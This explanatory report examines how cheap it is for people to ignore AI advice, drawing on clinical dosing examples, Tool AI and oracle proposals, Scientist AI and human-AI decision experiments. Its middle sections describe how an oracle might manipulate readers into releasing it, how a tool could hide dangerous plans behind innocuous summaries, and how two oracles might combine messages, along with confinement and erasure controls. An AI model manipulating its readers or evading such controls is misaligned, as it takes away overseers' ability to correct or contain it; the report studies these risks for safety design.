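# Ignorability as a safety property of advisory AI and its hidden costs

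## What it means for AI advice to be cheap to ignore

A hospital dosing program calculates how much of a drug a patient should get and shows the figure on a screen, but the patient receives nothing until a nurse or doctor acts on it. An infusion pump with the same calculation built in gives the dose by itself and keeps giving it until somebody intervenes. If the calculation is wrong by a factor of ten, a nurse can disregard the figure on the screen, but a nurse beside the pump has to notice the error and stop the machine while the drug is already flowing.

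The dosing program is an example of advisory deployment: use of a system whose output has no effect until a person acts on it. The pump is an example of decision-making deployment, in which the output takes effect unless a person intervenes. People often call advisory systems safer because a person can throw away a bad output at little cost, and proposals for "Tool AI", meaning AI that only advises, lean on the same thought. The property that does the work in this argument is ignorability: how little time, effort and penalty it costs a person to disregard an AI output. (Statisticians use the same word for something unrelated.)

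Ignorability depends on how easily a user can dismiss advice, how easily they can check it, and what penalty they face for rejecting it. A system can do well on one of these and badly on the others. A nurse may be able to dismiss an AI's suggested dose with a single click, but checking it takes longer, because the nurse has to look up the patient's weight and kidney function and redo the calculation. A nurse who cannot do that has no good reason either to accept the dose or to dismiss it. Even when dismissing the dose is quick, the nurse may have to justify the decision later. The hospital may require a written reason for every departure from the suggested dose, a senior colleague may ask about it, and a lawyer may ask too if the patient comes to harm.

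The two deployments also differ in what happens when nobody acts. The patient gets no dose if the doctor overlooks the screen, whereas the pump gives the calculated dose unless someone intervenes. Neither default is always safe, because some patients badly need the drug and the calculated dose may be wrong. Defaults can also make an advisory system work like an automatic one. If an order form opens with the suggested dose filled in, it is formally advisory because a doctor must still sign it, but a doctor who signs without reading has in effect let the software decide.

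### Four outcomes

Advice can be right or wrong, and a person can follow it or not, which gives four outcomes. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman et al., 2025) used a table of this kind to score people who reviewed AI suggestions. It calls following wrong advice undercorrection and rejecting right advice overcorrection.

| | Advice was right | Advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person follows it | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed (undercorrection) |
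| Person disregards it | Mistaken override (overcorrection) | Correct override |

An override is a person's decision not to follow the system's advice. The override rate, the share of outputs that people override, is easy to measure but by itself shows little about how well they tell right advice from wrong. Suppose a system suggests 1,000 doses to each of two hospital wards, and 100 of each ward's doses are wrong. A careful ward rejects 80 of the wrong doses and 20 of the right ones. A careless ward rejects 100 doses at random, 10 of them wrong. Both wards have an override rate of 10%, but 20 wrong doses get through in the careful ward and 90 in the careless one.

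Automation bias and alert fatigue are well-known failures that lead to opposite mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice without checking it, so people follow advice that is wrong. Alert fatigue is declining attention to warnings after many irrelevant ones, so people override warnings that are right. Alert fatigue is hard to detect by counting correct and mistaken overrides. If 95 of 100 warnings are irrelevant, a doctor who dismisses all of them unread makes 95 correct overrides and five mistaken ones, but those five warnings may be the only ones that mattered.

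The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two forms of automation bias, acting on incorrect advice and overlooking a problem because the system failed to flag it. The table does not cover the second form. Ignorability offers no protection against a missing warning, because there is no output to ignore.

It is not clear how common automation bias is among professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), a review of research on AI explanations, counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake or expertise in the tasks. In all four studies that did not find the bias, experts did tasks in their own field. This is mildly encouraging for hospitals, though thirteen studies is a small sample.

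An experiment by Beck and colleagues suggests that it is hard to correct both failures by adjusting how much work an override takes. In the experiment, 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports, and the researchers had planted the errors. Some participants only had to mark a figure as wrong. Others also had to type in the right one, and they rejected fewer figures, both correct and incorrect. Accuracy was 68% with the extra work and 66% without it, but the difference disappeared in regression models that accounted for participants' characteristics.

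### Easy dismissal as a design principle

Software designers wanted AI to be easy to ignore, so that it wouldn't annoy users, well before ignorability got much attention as a safety property. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) sets out twelve principles for programs that share a task with their user. The sixth is to provide efficient ways to start and stop an automated service. The seventh is to minimise the trouble that poor guesses cause, partly through "natural gestures for rejecting attempts at service".

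Horvitz's test case was LookOut, a program that read incoming email, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting, and then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar with a tentative appointment filled in. If it asked and got no answer, it waited a while and went away. The choice rested on expected utility. Write *p* for the probability that the user wants the service. Let *B* be the benefit of acting when the user does want it, compared with not acting, and let *C* be the cost of acting when the user does not. Acting is worthwhile when *pB* exceeds (1 − *p*)*C*, which puts the threshold at

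*p\** = *C* / (*B* + *C*).

If *B* is 0.6 and *C* is 0.2, the program should open the calendar whenever the chance that the user wants it is above one in four. If the calendar is made easier to close, so that *C* falls to 0.1, the threshold drops to one in seven. Horvitz gives a similar case, in which a bigger screen makes an unneeded calendar less of a nuisance and so justifies opening it on weaker evidence.

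The easier bad outputs are to ignore, the more of them it makes sense to show, which is awkward for the safety argument. At a threshold of one in seven, six out of seven of the most marginal offers are unwanted, even though the designer has made no mistake. This is harmless in a calendar, but with drug warnings it is likely to cause alert fatigue, because each needless warning uses up some of the attention that the next one needs. *C* doesn't include this loss of attention unless the designer adds it.

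LookOut kept learning from its user, as many later advisory systems would need to. If the user opened the calendar within a set time after reading a message, the program stored the message as relevant to scheduling. It also collected examples of irrelevant messages by watching what the user did. Ignoring an offer therefore affected the program's later guesses, and so its later offers. The signal was crude, since a user too busy to schedule a real meeting could leave the same record as one who had no meeting to schedule.

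Twenty years later, easy dismissal had become standard advice. In *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019) reduced 168 candidate recommendations to 18 guidelines and had 49 design practitioners look for examples of them in 20 popular products. The project was based at Microsoft and included Horvitz, and eight of the 18 guidelines correspond to principles he had proposed. Guideline 8, "Support efficient dismissal", is to make unwanted AI services easy to dismiss or ignore. The paper's example is a shopping site that shows recommendations low on the page, where a tester found them "easy to scroll past".

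Other guidelines in the set cover what should happen after a dismissal: 9 is about letting people correct an error, 13 about learning from their behaviour, and 15 about letting them give feedback during normal use. An early draft covered dismissal and correction in a single guideline, which the team split so that designers could check each separately. That helps with checking, but it also means that a product can fully meet guideline 8, on dismissal, and do nothing about 9, 13 or 15. A shopper who scrolls past a row of bad recommendations has lost perhaps a second, but has given the shop very little information about what was wrong with them. The products in the study were also things like music recommenders, navigation apps and email filters, so evidence that easy dismissal suits them does not show, without further argument, that it suits a dosing program.

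### Being free to refuse and being able to

A similar condition appears in the literature on nudges, which are ways of steering people's choices without forbidding anything or changing the financial incentives much. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized the term in 2008, required that a nudge be "easy and cheap to avoid". Sunstein (2024) counts reminders, warnings and GPS directions as nudges, and by that broad definition much advisory software nudges its users.

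Saghai (2013), in *Salvaging the concept of nudge*, points out that Thaler and Sunstein admitted they had no clear definition of "easily avoided". Saghai argues that leaving every option open is not enough, because a person may be unable to resist the push towards one of them. An influence is easy to resist only if the person can become aware of the pressure, can hold back the response it triggers, and is not in circumstances that seriously undermine either ability. A nurse at the end of a night shift with eleven patients waiting may well not meet the last condition, even if the "dismiss" button is within easy reach.

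Barton and Grüne-Yanoff (2015), in *From Libertarian Paternalism to Nudging*, add a distinction from the philosopher Luc Bovens between knowing that a certain kind of nudge exists and recognising a particular nudge when you encounter it. People can do both with a suggested dose on a screen, but perhaps only the first with the order of posts in an online feed. De Marco and Douglas, writing on an Oxford blog on practical ethics, argue, however, that a person can easily resist a nudge without being aware of it. In their example, Giovanni secretly nudges a diner, Liliana, towards a chocolate pudding, but she thinks about her diet and takes the salad.

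Liliana could do this because she already had a reason to prefer salad. Under Saghai's test, an influence is easy to resist if the person could effortlessly refuse *were she not to want* the thing in question, but Saghai concedes that the test does not apply where someone had no prior preference or belief for the influence to work against. Much AI advice is given in such cases. People consult a dosing program partly because they do not know the dose. They are free to refuse its answer, but they do not know when they should.

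The comparison with nudges also stops being useful here, because the nudge debate is mainly about freedom, while safety depends on whether people actually refuse the bad advice. A person who could easily have refused has kept their freedom whether or not the advice was good.

### Two claims about ignoring

The safeguard claim is that ignorability prevents harm because people discard bad outputs. There are good reasons to believe it. A doctor knows things that the software has no data on, such as how the patient looked this morning, and so can catch errors that the software misses. People also don't have to be perfect for ignorability to prevent harm. In the careful ward described above, staff stopped 80 wrong doses but also withheld 20 right ones. That does less harm than a pump that gives every dose as calculated, unless withholding a right dose is more than four times as harmful as giving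 a wrong one. The careless ward stopped 10 wrong doses and withheld 90 right ones, so it does less harm than the pump only if giving a wrong dose is more than nine times as harmful as withholding a right one.

The hidden-cost claim is that ignorability conceals failures and weakens the pressure to fix them. Its best theoretical support comes from the economist Albert Hirschman, who wrote about firms and organisations in decline. Dissatisfied people can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or complain, which he called voice. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, a 1980 article that shares its main title with his 1970 book, he recalled treating exit as generally costless unless loyalty holds a person back. Voice takes time and effort, and perhaps money. When exit is easy, people who would otherwise have complained may therefore leave instead. If discontented parents move their children from public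 to private schools, the officials who run the public schools may simply welcome the drop in complaints. Hirschman offered no formal model of how strong this effect is, so we can infer its direction from his argument but not its size.

Like exit, ignoring a piece of AI advice is easy, but the developer is less likely to notice it. A shop can see its sales fall when customers leave, but a nurse who dismisses a bad dose recommendation leaves the hospital's contract with the developer unchanged. The developer may learn of the problem only if the software keeps an override record, meaning data showing that someone disregarded the advice, and if possible why, in a form that the developer or operator can use. Ignoring advice is a silent exit when no such record exists, or when nobody with the power to change the software looks at it. Ignoring LookOut's advice was not silent, because the program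 adjusted its guesses to what the user did.

Defenders of ignorability can reasonably reply that complaints are a poor source of information too. Somebody has to take the trouble to complain, and when a pump delivers the wrong dose, the complaint may come after the injury. A full log of overrides, reviewed by an engineer assigned to it, could well be better than complaints. The dispute is therefore largely an empirical one about particular systems, and answering four questions helps to settle it.

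- **Do people ignore the right outputs?** Answering this takes some independent check on whether the advice was correct, since the two wards above had identical override rates.
- **Is there a usable override record?** A bare count of dismissals will not separate a wrong dose from a right dose shown at a bad moment. Somebody also has to act on what the record contains.
- **Who bears the cost of a failure?** When a nurse follows a wrong dose the patient suffers and the nurse may get the blame. If the developer loses nothing in either case, the pressure to improve has to come from somewhere else.
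- **What would automatic action have done?** It is tempting to imagine the same outputs taking effect with nobody in the way. But Horvitz's analysis typically sets a higher threshold for acting than for asking, and a developer who expects no human filter has reason to hold back the doubtful outputs that an advisory system would have put on the screen.

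## Tool AI, oracles and Scientist AI as proposals for AI that only advises

A nurse with enough time could work out a dose without the dosing program. But the best-known proposals for AI that only advises describe systems that would know far more than their users, so it is less clear what users gain from being free to reject an answer.

### Tool AI

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a research group that hoped to build a superintelligent AI with safe goals. One of his objections, which a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012), was that the institute had neglected a safer kind of system, the "tool".

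Karnofsky modelled tool AI on Google Maps, which scores several possible routes and displays the best one for the driver to use or discard. In Karnofsky's description, tools and agents both start by calculating which action *A* would maximise some parameter *P*, given a fixed set of data *D*. An agent then carries out *A*, while a tool shows *A* to the user, along with its likely intermediate effects and other high-scoring actions. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate calculating from executing in nearly all modern software, and so could write "report" where an agent would have "execute".

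The user's freedom to discard the answer protects against unintended mistakes. Karnofsky accepted that a tool might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, and in that case only a user who notices can prevent the harm. The protection against deception is that nothing in the program instructs it to get its answer accepted, so it has no incentive to trick anyone. Safety depends mostly on this absence of goals, because the user has to judge the options by the tool's own description of them, and the freedom to discard a bad plan gives little protection if the description makes the plan look good.

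Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute, doubted that users could judge the options at all. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), he imagines the chess computer Deep Blue telling a player to move a pawn or lose. If the player asks why, the full answer is a search tree of billions of move sequences. A tool might give a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, but people could not work out for themselves whether the protein would fold as described.

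Designers could require the tool to make its plans understandable, but then it has to choose explanations by their effect on the reader. Yudkowsky repeats a commenter's example of how this might go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the tool replies that death is certain and near. The patient commits suicide in despair, which gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the prediction true.

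Some answers are easier to check than Deep Blue's. Yudkowsky mentions that researchers took about 30 years to work out how to solve any position of a Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves. But anyone can check a 20-move solution by turning the cube, even if they can't tell whether a shorter one exists. A laboratory could make the protein and see how it folds. People can reject such answers selectively, because they can test each one before doing anything irreversible. A plan for reorganising an economy has no such test. Its readers can judge it only by the tool's track record, which may help them decide how far to trust the tool in general but not which of its plans are bad.

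Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, raised a related problem in *Tools versus agents* (2012). A disastrous plan would appear as a series of instructions to fund a certain laboratory or email a certain politician, not as "kill all humans", and users would depend on the tool's summary to learn where the instructions led. Armstrong concluded that writing good summaries was nearly the whole problem. People could not teach the tool to write them by comparing summaries of real plans, because they would not know what was being summarized. They could train it on toy problems and make spot checks, which Armstrong thought better than nothing but weak as a security measure.

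Armstrong found one difference in the tool's favour. If a plan began with a list of murders, people would stop after the first two, so the plan would not work and the tool would not rank it highly. But the plans that pass this filter are those that people do not want to stop, or do not want to stop until it is too late, so a powerful search for effective plans would also select for seductive ones.

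That depends on what *P* measures. If the tool ranks plans by what would happen if they were carried out, a persuasive description adds nothing to the score. If it ranks them by what will happen once it displays them, a bad plan that people accept can outrank a good plan that they reject. Karnofsky clearly meant the first kind of ranking. Today's language models do not fit that description well, because their developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, which selects wording for its effect on readers. The essayist Gwern notes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that fluent but wrong text easily fools these raters.

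### Oracles with goals

*Thinking inside the box* (2012), by Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, analyses a different proposal, the oracle AI, which it defines as an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. An oracle may well have goals, and much of its safety has to come from confinement. Karnofsky complained that the paper took "an agent trapped in a box" for granted, whereas a tool would contain no agent to trap.

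In this version, an oracle might undermine the reader's freedom to disregard its answers. According to *Oracle AI*, an encyclopedia entry on the LessWrong forum, the three authors discussed how an oracle might use its answers to exploit people's psychological weaknesses. They still concluded, cautiously, that oracles were probably safer than unconfined systems.

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a counterfactual oracle, intended to be safe without relying on the reader's judgement. The paper assumes a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, gets the highest possible reward if it escapes, and could give at least one answer that would eventually lead people to release it.

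1. People ask for the value of some quantity *F* that they can measure later, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The oracle produces an answer, *o*.
3. Occasionally, with some small probability, an "erasure" hides the answer from everyone.
4. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only afterwards do people read *o*.
5. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads *o*. An automatic system waits for the true value of *F* and rewards the oracle according to how close it came.

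Write *I* for a variable that equals 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. The reward is

*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *S* is a proper scoring rule, meaning one whose expected value is highest when *o* equals the expected value of *F*. The negative squared error, −(*F* − *o*)², is a common choice. Across the erased episodes,

average squared error = variance of *F* + (mean of *F* − *o*)².

If people read the answer *o*, it could affect both the mean and the variance of *F*, so an oracle with an ordinary reward could score well by choosing an answer that changes the world to match. If the answer is erased, *o* cannot affect *F*. The mean and variance are then fixed, and the best answer is the mean. When people do read the answer, the reward is zero whatever they do next, so the oracle gains nothing by persuading them to release it.

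*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) shows the same result in a diagram with two copies of the world, one where people read the answer and one where they do not. Only the second copy has a path to the reward.

The counterfactual oracle has a goal, which is to maximise reward, but it cannot advance that goal by influencing its readers, even if they follow every answer without thinking. This assumes that the oracle cannot manipulate the automatic scorer. Even if that holds, people could still use its honest forecasts to cause harm.

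In an erased episode, people must ignore the oracle's answer, and the answer is always scored so that the oracle can learn from it. When a nurse dismisses a recommended dose, there may be no such score to learn from.

### What the counterfactual oracle costs

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network as an oracle to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw the prediction, the companies earned between 0 and 25. When people did see it, a company earned 70% of what it would have earned otherwise plus 60% of the prediction. If a company would have earned 6, the trained oracle predicts 6, investors respond, and the company earns 7.8. Every profitable company earns 30% more than its published forecast, and more training does not help, because the oracle already correctly predicts what the company would earn if nobody saw the forecast. An ordinary oracle that learned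 from published forecasts could predict 10.5 for the company that would have earned 6 and be exactly right, because publishing that forecast would raise the profit to 10.5.

People sometimes need a forecast of what would happen if nobody read the forecast. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that someone who asks about future risks wants predictions that help people prevent the predicted harm. If an oracle says that a dam will fail unless somebody hears a warning, engineers can repair it. The paper also describes a variant in which answers are erased only in the oracle's internal planning model. No real answer has to be erased, but the result then depends on how good the model is.

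In the original design, the oracle learns only from answers that are erased before anyone reads them. If one answer in a hundred is erased, the oracle needs about a million questions to get 10,000 training examples. A higher rate would speed up learning but leave more people without an answer. They also can't ask a second oracle instead, because the first might anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second oracle's answer, rather than one in which they read neither.

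The largest drawback is probably the restriction to questions that a machine can score. If doctors ask whether a treatment will work and the answer is erased, somebody must still try the treatment, or the oracle has nothing to learn from. This design suits forecasts of share prices much better than advice on what to do.

Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed a low-bandwidth oracle, which can only choose from a list of answers that people have judged safe. To pick a research project, for example, its users could fund the oracle's choice alongside a random one and reward the oracle for how much better its choice does. But because people read every answer, a tip about a share may push up the share's price. The list must also stay short. If people are sure that messages are safe only up to five bits, two oracles could each contribute five bits to a dangerous ten-bit message.

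### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher, wants to keep goals out of the system. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, which would explain and predict events without trying to bring them about. One component would generate theories to explain the data, and another would answer questions by estimating probabilities. Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to work on AI that is safe by design.

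*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, published in the summer of 2026, sets out the programme's main safety argument. It concerns the Predictor, the part that estimates probabilities. Training pushes the Predictor towards the Bayesian posterior, which is how probable a statement is given all the evidence in the data. The data distinguish what someone said from what is true. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a company states that its product is safe. The Predictor learns that the company made the statement, and has to estimate separately whether the product is safe. Training is also "consequence-invariant", meaning that it doesn't reward the Predictor for steering events towards a preferred outcome.

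This resembles what erasure does for the counterfactual oracle. As an extra precaution, Bengio and colleagues suggest asking for predictions about a world in which the AI does not exist or has no effect, so that an election forecast, for example, could not influence the result. Such a forecast would have the same limitation as the 6 in the profit experiment.

This safety argument hardly depends on the reader's freedom to disregard an answer. Readers can ask the system to justify each step of its reasoning, which partly answers Yudkowsky's objection, but training is supposed to make the system honest whether or not anyone asks.

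A commenter on the 2025 proposal thought it distinguished too sharply between agents and non-agents. A program that classifies chess moves by quality becomes a chess player once somebody treats its outputs as moves. The commenter also argued that several theories might fit the data equally well, so a superintelligent system could choose among them without anyone noticing. A true Bayesian posterior would spread its probability across all of those theories. But any real system only approximates the posterior, and Bengio and colleagues claim firm guarantees only in the limit of increasing computing power.

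Someone who replied to the commenter argued more modestly that training is more likely to produce a dangerous agent if it rewards outcomes in the world, over long periods and with rapid feedback. A system that learns to raise a company's share price over several years would be near the high-risk end, and a system that developers score directly on its outputs would be near the low-risk end, though not guaranteed to be safe.

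### The pressure to stop asking

Even a safe adviser may not remain an adviser. Gwern's economic argument starts from Amdahl's law, by which the slowest step in a process limits the gain from speeding up the others. Suppose an AI takes nine minutes to prepare a decision and a person takes one minute to approve it. Removing the person saves a tenth of the time. If a better AI needs only one second, the person accounts for 60 of the 61 seconds, and removing them makes the process 61 times faster. The incentive to remove the person who can reject the AI's advice therefore grows as the AI gets faster.

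The person deciding whether to follow the advice may also become less useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they mainly picked among moves that programs suggested. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as a misclick. In this report's terms, mistaken overrides had begun to outweigh correct ones. Gwern also expects people to check a tool less as they trust it more.

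Gwern's other argument is that agents will be more intelligent, because a system that can act can also choose what to learn from. The Go program AlphaGo, for example, first learned to predict human moves and became superhuman only after playing against itself. An agent can always behave like a tool by taking no action, so in principle it can do at least as well as one. This argument is about what agents could achieve and doesn't show that they are worth the risk. Gwern also concedes that regulation or fear of disasters might slow or stop their adoption. Gwern lists Drexler (2019) as a dissenter, and reads *Reframing Superintelligence* as predicting that narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency.

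Karnofsky had considered that people might build agents to gain power over rivals, and replied that anyone that reckless would also ignore safety theory, so the remedy was security measures to stop them. But Gwern's argument applies even if nobody is reckless, as long as customers prefer software that does a task for them to software that tells them how to do it. Yudkowsky added that most software already acts without asking. For example, a car applies stability control without seeking the driver's approval.

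A tool that only advises can gradually become one that acts. A systems administrator commenting on Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) described writing programs that answer a question and, once they do so reliably, letting them act with as little human input as possible. Karnofsky similarly allows that developers might skip some human reviews of a tool's requests for data once those steps have proved dependable. Coding assistants have since moved from suggesting code to running it.

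Advice can also amount to action even when people formally make the decisions. Google Maps only displays routes, but so many drivers follow them that it changes the traffic, and Google learns from the result. Gwern therefore calls it a "secret agent". Each driver can still ignore the suggested route, but residents of a quiet street can't stop diverted cars from filling it, and a driver who ignored the app can still get stuck in the resulting traffic.

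### Stopping at advice, or supervising agents

Steven Byrnes (2019), in *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research*, accepted that agents would be more competitive than oracles but denied that this made oracles pointless. However capable a safe system is, Byrnes argued, someone will be tempted to build a stronger and less safe one, so people must agree to stop at some point, and oracles are a good place to stop. They could already speed up research and help people design better oracles or even a safe agent. A rogue employee would probably find it harder to turn an oracle into an unrestrained agent than to remove the restraints from an existing agent. A rule that advanced AI may only put pixels on a screen is also simpler to audit than a rule limiting an agent's impact.

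Byrnes assumed throughout his post that somebody had solved the technical problem of making oracles honest. In 2022 he added that the post had errors and no longer reflected his thinking. The point about auditing still has some merit, but an inspector who confirms that a system only displays text doesn't learn whether people read the text before acting on it. One commenter objected that people might remain in the loop without making much difference.

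Bengio told Fortune (2026) that the pressure to automate work and cut costs is "irresistible". The Scientist AI proposal does not depend on everyone giving up agents. If companies build them anyway, a Scientist AI could serve as a guardrail by estimating the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if the risk is too high. So far, LawZero describes this as something it expects the system to do.

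A guardrail of this kind is no longer advisory but a decision-making deployment, by the definitions used here. If an agent proposes to install a software patch and the estimated risk exceeds the limit, the guardrail blocks the installation without anyone having to agree. It protects people only if the agent and its operators cannot easily ignore it. Operators would still need some way to challenge a refusal, because a wrong one could block an urgently needed patch.

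*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* acknowledges that the Predictor could also become part of an agent. Someone would only have to ask it what to do to achieve a goal, carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again. The Predictor would not need a goal of its own, because the person or program asking the questions would supply one. To address this, Bengio and colleagues propose combining technical guardrails with security around the system and legal limits on its use.

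## Experiments on whether people ignore the right advice

The designers of oracles and Scientist AI try to make answers safe before anyone reads them. Most advisory software has no such protection, so its users have to catch its mistakes. A short calculation shows how good users must be at catching mistakes for advice to be more accurate than automatic action.

### When advice beats automation

Suppose a dosing program is right with probability *p*. Nurses follow right advice at rate *h* and wrong advice at rate *f*. When they ignore the advice, they work out the dose themselves, with accuracy *a* when the advice was right and *b* when it was wrong. *a* and *b* can differ because the cases the program gets wrong may also be hard for nurses. *a* can be above zero because a nurse who ignores a right dose may still choose the same dose or an equally good one.

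The patient gets a right dose if the nurse follows right advice, with probability *ph*. The same happens if the nurse ignores right advice but calculates correctly, with probability *p*(1 − *h*)*a*, or ignores wrong advice and calculates correctly, with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*b*. Adding these up gives

advisory accuracy = *p*[*h* + (1 − *h*)*a*] + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*b*.

An infusion pump that gives every dose as calculated has accuracy *p*. Subtracting *p* from the advisory figure shows that advice beats automation only when

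(1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*b* > *p*(1 − *h*)(1 − *a*).

The left side is the share of doses in which nurses fix the program's error, and the right side is the share in which they replace a correct dose with a wrong one. If *h* = 0.8, *f* = 0.5, *a* = 0.7 and *b* = 0.6, then 1,000 doses turn out as follows.

| | Program right 70% of the time | Program right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Right doses from the pump | 700 | 900 |
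| Program errors that nurses repair | 90 | 30 |
| Right doses that nurses replace with wrong ones | 42 | 54 |
| Right doses when nurses decide | 748 | 876 |

With the weaker program, advice gives 74.8% accuracy, compared with 70% for automation. With the stronger one, it gives 87.6%, compared with 90%. The nurses are equally good at telling right doses from wrong ones in both cases, but with the stronger program they have fewer errors to correct and more right doses that they could wrongly change. Advice and automation are equally accurate when the program's own accuracy, *p*, is 5/6, or about 83%.

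Real nurses would probably start to trust a program that was usually right. If *h* rose to 0.95 and *f* to 0.8, advisory accuracy with the stronger program would be just under 90%, almost the same as the pump's, because nurses would hardly change anything.

The model counts all errors as equally harmful. With the stronger program, nurses repair 30 errors and introduce 54, but they still reduce total harm if the average error they repair is more than 1.8 times as harmful as the average error they introduce. That is plausible if the program's errors include tenfold overdoses and the nurses' errors are mostly slight.

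Averages also hide errors that cluster. A faulty update might miscalculate the dose for every child on a ward in the same week. Nurses who notice the pattern could reject all the later doses, which a pump could not do. But if the wrong doses look reasonable, every nurse may accept them for the same reason, and the average over the year could still look good. The model also leaves out the time nurses spend checking.

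### How well people choose what to reject

On a question with two possible answers, rejecting right advice always gives a wrong answer, and rejecting wrong advice always gives a right one. So *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, and advice beats automation only if people make more correct overrides than mistaken ones.

In an experiment from November 2026, people made more than twice as many mistaken overrides as correct ones. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) showed 240 people listings for used cars and asked whether each price was reasonable or too high. The participants had some experience of buying or assessing used cars, but none were dealers. Each judged 16 listings using photographs, technical details and advice from the language model GPT-5.1. Three car experts determined the right answers, and the researchers chose listings so that the AI would be right 75%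 of the time.

Participants overrode 30.5% of the advice, mistakenly in 20.8% of all cases and correctly in 9.7%. They were therefore right about 64% of the time, 11 percentage points less than if they had accepted all the advice. Rejecting the same amount of advice at random would have produced mistaken overrides in about 22.9% of cases and correct ones in 7.6%. Participants did only slightly better than that, so they were closer to the careless hospital ward described earlier than to the careful one.

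In the model's terms, they followed 72% of the right advice and 61% of the wrong advice. At those rates, advice would beat automation only if the AI was right less than about 58% of the time.

More information about the AI's reasoning did not help people tell right advice from wrong. Some participants also saw the AI's assessments based on the photographs alone and on the technical details alone. They followed right advice more often than participants who did not see these (74.7% against 69.8%) but rejected wrong advice less often (35.8% against 41.9%). The change came from listings where the two assessments agreed. On those, seeing the agreement cut the rejection of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25%, although the researchers had arranged the listings so that agreement was unrelated to whether the AI was right. When the assessments conflicted, seeing the conflict did not change people's behavior.

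The participants were laypeople who received a fixed payment of £2.50 and never learned whether they had been right. Professionals may know things that the software doesn't, as in the later cases of clinicians responding to red alerts in Nairobi and caseworkers who rejected faulty risk scores. The experiment also had no group that worked without AI, so it does not show whether the advice was better than none.

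*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23). In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

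The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI did, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment in which the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People classifying images of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all of its answers.

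Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, ignorability gives the least protection to people who know least about the subject. AI has improved greatly since 2023, so more tasks now probably resemble the hotel review task than the bird task.

A reanalysis of the same research by Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, gives more hopeful results. Only 10 of the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis included a condition in which participants were told the right answers. People and AI together tended to do worse than the better of the two alone when people got no such feedback (*g* = −0.17) and slightly better when they did (*g* = 0.12), though both estimates were uncertain. The difference was larger in experiments where the AI explained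 its answers (*g* = −0.31 without feedback and 0.30 with it).

None of the 74 papers varied feedback within an experiment, so something else about those studies may explain the difference. But people plausibly need feedback to learn which advice to reject. A nurse who changes a suggested dose may never find out whether the original would have been better. An override record that included what happened to the patient could help the nurse as well as the developer.

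### Judging separately

One way around people's difficulty in judging advice is not to show it to them. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, published in April 2026 with a different group of co-authors, compared ordinary advice with a procedure called the hybrid confirmation tree:

1. A person and an AI judge the same case separately.
2. If they agree, their answer stands.
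3. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer either, breaks the tie.

The researchers simulated this procedure by combining judgments from 10 existing datasets, so no one actually used it. The datasets contained about 41,800 judgments on subjects such as skin cancer, deepfakes and the likelihood of rearrest. The tree was more accurate than AI advice in all 10 datasets, and by 4.45 percentage points when the datasets were pooled.

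The advantage came from cases where the person and the AI disagreed. People who saw advice that contradicted their first judgment rejected it 80% of the time when it was wrong, but also 66% of the time when it was right. Tiebreakers rejected the AI's answer less often in both cases, 47% of the time when it was wrong and 29% when it was right.

Suppose the AI is right in 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, a person working alone is right in 700, and their errors are independent. Both are right in 560 cases, only the AI in 240, only the person in 140, and neither in 60. At the rates above, a person who sees the advice switches to the AI's right answer in about 82 of the 240 cases and keeps their own right answer in 112 of the 140. With the 560 cases where both are right, that makes 754 right answers. A tiebreaker picks the AI's right answer in about 170 cases and the first person's in about 66, which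 brings the total to 796.

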